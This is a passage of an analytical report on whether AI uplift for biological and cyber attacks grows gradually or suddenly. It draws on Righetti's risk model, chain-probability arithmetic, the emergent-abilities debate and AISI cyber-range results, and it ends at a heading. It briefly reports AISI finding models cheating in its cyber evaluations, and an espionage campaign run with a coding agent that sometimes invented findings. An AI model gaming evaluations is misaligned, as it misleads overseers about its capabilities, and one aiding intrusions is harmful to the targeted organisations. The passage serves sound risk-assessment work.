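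Persistence is the easiest of these differences to quantify. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, used past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters to estimate how long people attempting a biological attack would keep going. Of those who put in at least one month, he estimates that 32% would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. The share is roughly one divided by the number of months. If a model cut the time needed for a project from twelve months to six, about twice as many people would persist long enough to finish. Cutting it to nine months would increase the number by about a third. AISI reports that models take seconds to write protocols that take experts several hours, although writing is only a small part of such a project.

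Righetti draws a less gradual conclusion from the same estimates. In the survey he used, most of the expected successes among STEM graduates came from the few who would persist for at least a year. Since most people would give up much sooner, he argues that a model would have to get novices through the work within three to six months to make a large difference. Smaller time savings help some people, but most of the uplift may not come until models are much better.

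### Righetti's model of the risk

Righetti built these ideas into a numerical model of one threat, in which one to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He identifies three technical barriers. The attackers must find a pathogen capable of causing an epidemic, have the laboratory skill to make it, and manage the practical side of the operation without being stopped.

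Many of the experts he interviewed doubted that any one of these barriers blocks every attempt, or that removing one would guarantee success. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one barrier raises the risk somewhat, and removing several can multiply it.

The model has six quantities, which Righetti multiplies together:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

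He estimates the first four separately for three types of people. His central estimates without further help from AI are:

| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Of those, could manage the operation | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

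He gives a released pathogen a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. Multiplying these figures and adding up the three groups gives an annual probability of about 0.16%. His simulations, which draw each quantity from a range, give 0.15%. Almost three-quarters of this risk comes from the biologists, although they are by far the smallest group. So people who already have most of the necessary skill matter a great deal before models can do much for novices.

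Righetti next considers a future AI system that passes two thresholds. In a randomised trial, it would raise the share of STEM graduates who complete the laboratory work from 1% to 11%. It would also help them write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory, with an average score of 7 out of 9. He estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic would rise to about 1.0%, and that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

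The extra 10 percentage points account for only part of that increase. Righetti also assumes that a system this capable would help the other two groups, and that more people would try once success became more likely. He leaves operational success unchanged, because better plans would roughly offset the newcomers' lower ability. Applying his changes one after another to the central estimates shows how much each contributes.

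| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| STEM graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The gain in laboratory skill that defines the threshold raises the probability to about 0.5%. The rest of the increase depends on assumptions about who else benefits and how people respond.

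### A threshold drawn on a slope

In the model, with everything else held constant, each additional percentage point of laboratory success among STEM graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to the annual probability. An increase of 1 point would raise it from 0.16% to 0.19%, 5 points to 0.32%, and 20 points to 0.79%. Righetti gives 10 points as an example of a test result that might indicate meaningful help to an attacker, but the probability does not jump there. A language model that produced a 9-point increase would fall below that threshold while adding nine-tenths as much risk as a 10-point increase. The score of 7 out of 9 for attack plans is also a chosen point on a scale.

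Expected deaths rise faster than linearly if people's ability and willingness to cause harm grow together. When Righetti raised the assumed laboratory success rate of STEM graduates to 10% and changed nothing else, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only the share of people who would try, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both took them above 100,000. The rise is still continuous, but a moderate improvement in models could have a large effect if it also persuaded more people to try.

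The line is straight because the model multiplies its quantities together, so its shape is not evidence that the real world works this way. Righetti's model also starts with a change in people's success rates and calculates the risk from it, without predicting how those rates depend on AI capability. The same equation would describe a gradual rise in risk if five generations of AI models each added 2 percentage points to STEM graduates' success rate, or a sudden jump if one generation added all 10. The model therefore supports the claim that partial uplift carries partial risk, but doesn't show how suddenly uplift arrives.

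Righetti estimates that if AI could also remove the remaining barrier by helping to find a more dangerous pathogen, the annual probability would rise only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000. A count of successful attacks could therefore look almost flat while expected harm more than tripled.

All these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the annual probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the future system and from 0.15% to 13% with it. He considers the number of people and the severity of epidemics the best-supported quantities. He is much less confident about how many people would try, because attempts are rare and the public record probably misses some.

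Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The reviewers had read his draft first, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Individual estimates also differed widely, and some of the 90% ranges did not overlap.

The reviewers' figures imply that the probability rises sixfold, close to Righetti's sevenfold increase. The six experts considered separately gave a smaller increase, from 0.2% to 0.6%. These ratios are probably more reliable than the probabilities themselves, because an error in the number of people who would try, or in the chance that a release causes an epidemic, changes the estimates with and without the future system by about the same proportion.

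## How steady gains at each step can produce a sudden rise in completed attempts

Righetti estimated the risk from a whole population by multiplying several quantities, and the chance that a single attempt succeeds can be calculated the same way. An attacker who faces ten stages must pass all ten to succeed. The chance of doing so can stay tiny even as language models make each stage much easier, and then rise quickly.

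Call the number of stages n and the chance of passing each one p. If success at one stage doesn't change the odds at the others, the chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself n times:

chance of completion = p^n

For ten stages, this gives:

| Chance of passing each stage | Average number of stages passed before the first failure | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
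| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 90.4% |

In a task with ten independent steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.7 adds fewer than 3 completions per 100 attempts. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, a smaller improvement, adds 49. The average attempt also gets further as this chance rises, but those gains are much more even, so a test that gave credit for partial progress would show improvement long before many people finished.

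The rise comes later when an attempt has more stages. To have an even chance of finishing, an attacker needs a probability of success at each stage (p) of about 0.87 with five stages, 0.93 with ten and 0.97 with twenty.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses this multiplication to explain how small differences in workers' skill could produce enormous differences in income between countries. The title refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Kremer assumes that a firm can't make up for low quality with greater quantity, for example by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones. If the same is true of an attack, a group that is bad at one stage gains little by recruiting more people who are equally bad at it.

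### The same chain in ratios and in percentage points

Raising the chance of success at one stage from 0.5 to 0.6 always multiplies the chance of completion by 1.2, but the gain in percentage points depends on the other nine stages.

| Chance of passing each of the other nine stages | Completion before | Completion after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.02 |
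| 0.8 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 31.5% | 37.8% | 6.3 |

Kremer found the same pattern in firms. A more skilled worker adds more to output when the other workers are also skilled, so the firms with the best staff will pay the most for another good recruit. By the same reasoning, a language model that helps with one stage of an attack adds the most completed attacks among people who are already good at the other stages.

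The contrast between relative and absolute uplift is larger when every stage improves together. In a ten-stage attempt, raising the chance of passing each stage from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the completion rate by 29 but adds less than 3 percentage points. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 multiplies the completion rate by only 5.6 but adds 49 percentage points. Relative uplift would therefore be largest among the weaker models, while absolute uplift would stay close to zero until models are much more capable.

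Small trials can easily miss the early part of this rise. A trial might compare 75 people without a language model, who pass each of ten stages half the time, with 75 people who have one and pass each stage 70% of the time. On average, about two people with the model would complete all ten stages, and almost none without it would. In about one trial in nine, nobody in either group would finish. Researchers would probably report no significant uplift, even though the model made completion 29 times as likely.

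### How quickly the stages improve

Whether completion rises suddenly depends on how quickly p, the probability of success at each step, increases with capability. If p rose evenly from 0 to 1 along the capability scale, half of the total rise in completion would come in the last 7% of the scale, which is clearly a sudden rise. But the last gains in reliability may take the most work, since raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 means eliminating nine out of ten failures.

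Suppose an attempt has ten stages, each initially with a 50% chance of success, and each new generation of language models halves the failure rate at every stage. The share of attempts completed would rise from 0.1% to 5.6%, 26%, 52%, 73% and then 85%. The rise is steep, but it takes several generations, and none adds more than about 26 percentage points. If one generation instead cut failure rates by nine-tenths, completion would jump from 0.1% to 60%.

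So a long chain guarantees a flat start, but not a sudden climb. For that, reliability also has to improve quickly.

### Who benefits from a shorter chain

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) applies this kind of reasoning to biological attacks. It describes a chain of independent steps from an actor's intention to a biological event. An actor's chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power. Power follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. The paper concludes that if an attack did occur, a highly powered actor would probably be responsible. With fewer steps, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

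Suppose an attack has ten stages, and 1,000 weak actors pass each stage half the time while 10 strong actors pass each one 95% of the time. The weak actors would complete about 1 attack between them and the strong ones about 6. Removing five stages would raise those totals to about 31 and 8, because it multiplies each weak actor's chance of finishing by 32 and each strong actor's by only 1.3.

A language model that can reliably carry out a stage by itself in effect removes that stage. If models took over these five stages one at a time, the expected number of attacks by weak actors would double each time, from about 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31. Removing the last stage would add about 15 attacks, compared with only one for the first.

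### Hard steps

Real stages are unlikely to be equally difficult. An attacker who passes nine stages 90% of the time and the tenth only 1% of the time would complete about 0.4% of attempts, and could not exceed 1% however good they became at the other nine. If a language model then raised their success rate at the tenth stage to 50%, they would complete about 19%. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that the most difficult step is the main limit on what actors can achieve.

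As with the scarce inputs discussed earlier, a hard step sharpens the climb only if models master it over a narrow range of capability.

The size of the jump also depends on progress at the other stages. If the attacker had passed each of the nine easier stages half the time, the same improvement at the hard step would have raised completion to 0.1%. If the attacker had passed each of them 99% of the time, it would have raised completion to 46%. Help from an earlier model that seemed useless can therefore become valuable once a later model helps with the hard step.

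### Retries

Attackers may also get more than one try. The chance of failing k independent tries in a row is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of passing a stage within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try at a stage succeeds with probability p = 0.7, allowing three tries per stage raises the chance of passing it to 0.973 and the chance of completing the ten-stage chain from 2.8% to 76%. Three tries at the whole chain, starting from the beginning each time, give an 8% chance. The difference comes from knowing which stage failed and being able to repeat it alone.

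Kremer considers production in which workers can catch mistakes between stages. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A language model that is good at diagnosing faults could similarly help an attacker catch mistakes between stages. This could greatly raise the share of attempts that are completed without improving the chance of passing a stage on the first try.

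Retries make the rise come earlier and can also make it sharper. With three tries, halving the chance of failure on each try cuts the chance of failing the stage to an eighth of what it was. If a new generation of models raised p from 0.2 to 0.6, the completion rate would rise from 0.1% to 52% with three tries per stage, but would reach only 0.6% with one.

These figures assume that the attacker can try again after a failure. A failure that alerts the police or uses up scarce material may end the attempt. Repeating a stage also helps little if the attacker makes the same mistake every time.

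### Shared causes of failure

Stages can also fail for the same reason. Suppose half of all attempts come from well-organised groups that pass each stage 90% of the time, and half from groups that pass each stage 50% of the time. The average pass rate per stage is 70%, but 17.5% of attempts are completed, compared with 2.8% in the table, because successes cluster in the same attempts. In the extreme case, one cause determines the outcome of every stage, so an attempt that passes the first stage passes them all, and the chance of completion is p.

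Shared causes therefore flatten the curve, because completion stays closer to the average success rate at each stage. Testing the stages separately and multiplying the results would underestimate completion here by a factor of six. The same method can overestimate completion if unnoticed mistakes at an early stage make later stages harder.

Fixing a shared cause of failure can produce a jump. If an AI agent loses track of its goal in 90% of long attempts, it can't complete more than 10% of them, however good it is at each stage. A release that fixed this fault would remove that limit immediately.

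### Human skill in place of the language model

A person can also carry out some stages unaided and use a language model for the rest. The table below compares two people who use the model only for the stages it does better than they do. Without help, the novice has a 10% chance of passing each stage. The skilled person has a 90% chance of passing each of seven stages and a 10% chance for each of the other three.

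| Language model's chance of passing each stage | Novice's chance of completion | Skilled person's chance of completion |
|---|---|---|
| No model | About 0% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 16.4% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 24.5% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 34.9% |

The novice gets more than two-thirds of the total increase in the last row, while the skilled person gains fairly steadily throughout. The skilled person needs help with only three stages, so the model's success rate enters the calculation three times instead of ten. This flattens the skilled person's curve. As the previous section described, the curve is flatter still across a population because people lack different things.

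The table applies only if both people know when to rely on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices often did worse than the model they were using, so the benefit may come later than the table shows, particularly for people who can't judge the model's advice.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much of the same reasoning appears in the debate about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly, which the first section introduced. Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, another family of models, improved sharply at 68 billion.

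A smaller model's failure at a task also did not reliably predict that larger models would fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context, and its developers suggested that a different design might be needed. PaLM, a larger model without major design changes, later beat chance.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used the chain formula to explain sudden jumps in language models' measured abilities. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly p^L. Accuracy on long answers can then rise sharply while p improves smoothly. They acknowledged that errors on different tokens aren't independent, but found that the approximation reproduced the general shape of the published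 jumps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this explanation on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. With many more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the tasks turned out to be slightly better than chance. The original tests had been too small to detect such low success rates.

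"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. It also reports deliberately producing the same effect in image-recognition networks. The networks improved smoothly at reading single handwritten digits, but seemed to acquire an ability abruptly when they scored only for reading every digit in a set correctly.

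*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Leonardo Berti and colleagues, reports that models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the success rate per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. The per-digit rate would then have risen by about 19 percentage points for each doubling in size between the first two models, and by about 13 between the last two, so it did not speed up. Much of the apparent jump comes from multiplying the per-digit rates together and from having no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

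### Jumps that survive finer scoring

The chain formula doesn't explain every sudden jump. Wei and colleagues accepted that exact-answer scoring could make compounding improvements look sudden, but pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string. Berti and colleagues add that some tasks, including translation from French to English, showed jumps even when answers earned partial credit.

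They also question the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used for arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model gives 2724, only one token needs correcting, but the answer is wrong by 7,000. This is a good objection, and it applies even more strongly to attacks, because an attack that completes nine stages out of ten looks close to success but may achieve nothing.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, provides stronger evidence that some jumps are real. They trained more than 30 models and compared each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with its performance on twelve tests. On eight tests, performance improved smoothly as loss fell. On the other four, which were difficult exams and mathematical word problems, performance stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2.

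This threshold, mentioned in the first section, remained under continuous measures, although one of them had begun to improve earlier. The paper argues that this early improvement did not necessarily reflect better performance on the exam. Once models passed the threshold, their scores climbed gradually, so the result is stronger evidence of a sudden start than of a sudden rise to high performance.

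A result from Gu and colleagues, described by Berti and colleagues, may be more relevant to specialised knowledge. Gu and colleagues trained models on a large amount of web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. Below a certain share of biographies in the mixture, models memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds appeared under a continuous measure. Rare technical knowledge might behave similarly, although being able to use a fact takes much more than learning it.

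### Training runs that differ only by chance

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. Training begins with random numbers, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much a result depends on the seed. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds on simple tasks, such as adding numbers longer than any they had seen in training.

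At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing badly. As size increased, a larger share succeeded. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. A researcher who followed one seed across sizes could see either a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on luck.

The clusters remained under a continuous measure. They also appeared in a partial test on a real language model. Zhao and colleagues reset the model's final layers 80 times, each time training it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the resulting copies scored near zero because they didn't give answers in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large scored at least 25% every time.

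These were small or partly reset models, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones. If it does, one developer's model could acquire a dangerous ability that a similar model from another developer lacks. The probability that a model has the ability would rise gradually with scale, but each release would either show a jump in ability or not. Testing one model would also provide only weak evidence about whether its developer would get the same ability by training the same design again.

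Performance gains tend to look smoother in larger samples of models. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang examined 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. But pooling models with different designs and training can blur a jump that occurs within one model family, so this result doesn't show that individual abilities always develop gradually.

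Some of the dispute is about what "emergent" means. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the debate over measures misses the point, because abilities that arise from the interaction of many simple components are genuinely emergent. An ability could meet that definition and still improve smoothly, so the argument doesn't settle whether uplift rises in steps or continuously.

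### When all-or-nothing scoring is right

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, and they note that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences. For an attack, the best measure depends on what causes harm. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.95 across ten stages, a score that gives equal credit for each stage rises from 80% to 95%, while the number of successes in 1,000 attempts rises from 107 to 599. If only finished attacks do damage, damage per attempt has risen more than fivefold, and most of that change is not visible in the smoother score.

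The smoother score is still better for prediction. When p is 0.6, a test of 100 full attempts would produce no completions more than half the time, so the result would often look no different from a test at 0.5. Testers could detect the improvement much more easily by measuring the stages. But those measurements are difficult to turn into a forecast. If testers estimate p at 0.9 but the true value could be between 0.85 and 0.95, the chance of completing ten stages could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If they left a hard step out of the test, even the lower figure could be far too high.

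Harm begins to rise earlier when unfinished attacks also do damage. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 more than doubles the average number of stages an attempt gets through, from 1.0 to 2.3, even though fewer than 3% of attempts reach the end. Testers can directly check how well the chain formula describes real language models in simulated computer networks, where they can count both stages passed and attacks completed.

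## What simulated cyberattacks show

AISI tests language models in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, giving successive models the same long sequence of steps towards a final objective.

Most tests of cyber skill are much shorter than a real intrusion, which can require dozens of steps in a row. AISI also sets models separate tasks that each test one skill. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at the expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

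AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help. In the main tests, it can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

### Steps completed and attacks finished

For a long time, models completed more steps of simulated cyberattacks without finishing one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a March 2026 account by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, of a simulated attack on a company. The best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier, and got more than halfway. No public model had reached the end, so a pass/fail score would have shown no progress.

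A model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished 1 attempt in 10. The leading American models, all closed, averaged 28.5 steps, and the most reliable finished 6 and 7 attempts out of 10. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, had reached step 11.

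The last column of the table gives the completion rate that the chain formula predicts for a model that on average completes the number of steps shown and has the same chance of passing each of the 32 steps.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts finished | Predicted completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
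| Leading closed models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

The completion rate stays at zero at first, as the formula predicts, and then rises steeply but fairly evenly, by about 5 percentage points for each extra step in the average. The two measures are not independent, however, because every finished attempt counts as 32 steps in the average.

Ten attempts per model are also very few. Three completions in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. The first completions aren't decisive either, because if Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had been equally likely to finish, all three would have gone to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. But the rise from no completions in 10 attempts to 13 in 20 is much too large to be due to chance.

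### Where attempts fail

The formula gets the general shape right but predicts too many completions in every row. The first three models together had 4 completions in 30 attempts, while the formula predicts about 9.

The unfinished attempts also got further than the 12 or 13 steps the formula predicts. Taking the finished attempts out of the averages leaves about 16 steps for Opus 4.6, 15 for Kimi K3 and 18 for Mythos Preview. Models seem to get through the early steps fairly reliably and then fail at harder ones. In the extreme case, a model that always completed 16 steps and then failed at the next would average 16 without ever finishing.

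Shared causes of failure would have the opposite effect, making completion more common than the formula predicts.

The NCSC provides more direct evidence. It reports that performance fell sharply in phases where models had little relevant training data and in phases that required managing several processes at once. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a model may stall like this because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. An attempt that runs out of tokens would look much the same.

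AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", shows how much the difficulty of individual steps can matter. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that it simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps. To average 22 steps on The Last Ones, a model needs about a 97.6% chance of passing each one. At that rate, it would finish a seven-step chain 84% of the time. But the first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed to finish Cooling Tower, getting stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial controls. The later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

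A hard step in one test may not appear in another. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 also took a test of 41 tasks on exploiting known software flaws. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which the leading models reached on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 still finished The Last Ones once, though a developer might have taken its result on the 41 tasks as evidence that it was below some threshold for serious attacks.

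### More computation, more completions

The number of completions also depends on how much computation a model may use in each attempt. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones on a budget of under 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have reported that Mythos Preview could not finish it. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so the larger budget is not much of an obstacle for an attacker.

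AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate on its shorter cyber tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points. The rise is smooth because it combines many separate thresholds, as in the varied population described earlier. Each task needs a minimum number of tokens, so a model with a larger budget can complete more tasks. The minimum is higher for tasks that take people longer. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. About 8% of AISI's shorter tasks needed at least 10 million tokens.

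How a model uses its token budget also matters on long tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks in which a model's earlier actions change what it has to work with, as in a cyber range. This fits the earlier arithmetic on retries, where repeating one failed stage helped far more than restarting the whole chain.

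These results suggest that a threshold shouldn't be defined by the model alone. Mythos Preview is below the threshold for The Last Ones with 10 million tokens but sometimes above it with 100 million. If computation becomes cheaper, a model can start to provide help that few people could have afforded when it was released.

But extra computation can't make every older model match a newer one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes AISI's chart of steps completed against tokens used, on which older models such as GPT-4o level off early while the newest climb steeply after the first million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually achieve more with large token budgets. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation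 of a larger one needs about 25 times as much computation at run time to match it, and finds that performance eventually levels off. More run-time computation can therefore move the threshold a long way but can't remove it.

### How fast cyber capability doubles

AISI tracks progress by estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would take to do it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

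AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from software tests by METR, an independent research organisation.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The size of the improvement is hard to measure because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. When AISI published these results, it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the earlier trend or the start of a faster one.

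The speed of the trend also depends on the token limit. For models released over the year to mid-2026, AISI found the trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. A small token limit may therefore have led to underestimates of earlier progress, which would explain part of the apparent break in April.

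Even a steady trend can make a particular attack feasible suddenly. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the best models go from five-hour tasks to twenty-hour tasks in just over nine months.

Later releases improved at an uneven pace. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, judged OpenAI's July model only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. The next generation was a much larger advance.

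### A harder range, solved at the first test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Zero Energy had stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for models to find, as it had in the earlier range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last "a lot longer".

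This is the sharpest rise in AISI's published range results, from no successful attempts to success on every attempt in one generation. The NCSC also called the change a step in the title of its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

In other tests of the same two generations, the newer model did much better, but the older one already had some success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several sets of tasks.

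| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's attacks on real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| The same, medium | 15% | 30% |
| The same, hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same, hardest | 0% | 0% |

A single advance in capability took one task from impossible to routine, roughly doubled success on several others and made no visible difference to the hardest. Much smaller gains at each step of a long chain can produce a jump from impossible to routine, but one new skill could also produce it.

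The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed to complete Zero Energy, nearly completed an easier attack, The Last Ones. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledged that the model might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Because no model between the two generations was tested, the results also can't show whether performance jumped or rose steeply but continuously.

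Once completion reaches 100%, it can't rise further, but attacks can still become faster and cheaper. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical success took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra.

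### From simulations to real attacks

All these networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards on the closed models. An active defender could add a hard step near the beginning, or end an attempt when the model could otherwise have retried many times. Either would keep completion rates low for longer as models improve.

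Models can also score points in ways the testers did not intend. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating that testers miss could inflate scores.

Cyber ranges also measure what a model can do alone, whereas uplift is how much better a person does with the model than without it. AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker. A person can take over where a model gets stuck, so a model that never finishes an attack alone may still be useful to an attacker.

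A real case suggests that this happens. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, seven months before any model finished The Last Ones. A state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and broke into a small number of them. People made a few key decisions and had to check the results, because the model sometimes invented findings. Nobody knows how many of the intrusions the group could have managed without AI, so we can't calculate the uplift from this case. But it is good evidence that a model can be useful to skilled attackers even if its completion score is zero.

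It is much less clear that these results apply to biology. In a cyber range, a model can test an idea within minutes, see whether it worked and easily try again. AISI found that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work in this way. On a set of medical questions, by contrast, every model's performance levelled off within the usual computation limit. Laboratory work gives slower feedback, and a failed attempt can use up days and materials. Someone must also carry out the physical steps, however much computation the model has.

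## Whether hands-on laboratory skill is a sharp barrier

Laboratory work takes physical skills that cyber ranges don't test, such as measuring tiny amounts of liquid, keeping samples free of contamination and noticing when cells look unhealthy. People usually learn this tacit knowledge through practice, which makes it the leading candidate for a sharp barrier in biology. If it is a single barrier that takes years of training to overcome, good written advice may add almost nothing to the number of completed attacks. If it is a mixture of skills, some of which people can learn in weeks, models could help with a few of them now and with others later.

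### Kinds of tacit knowledge

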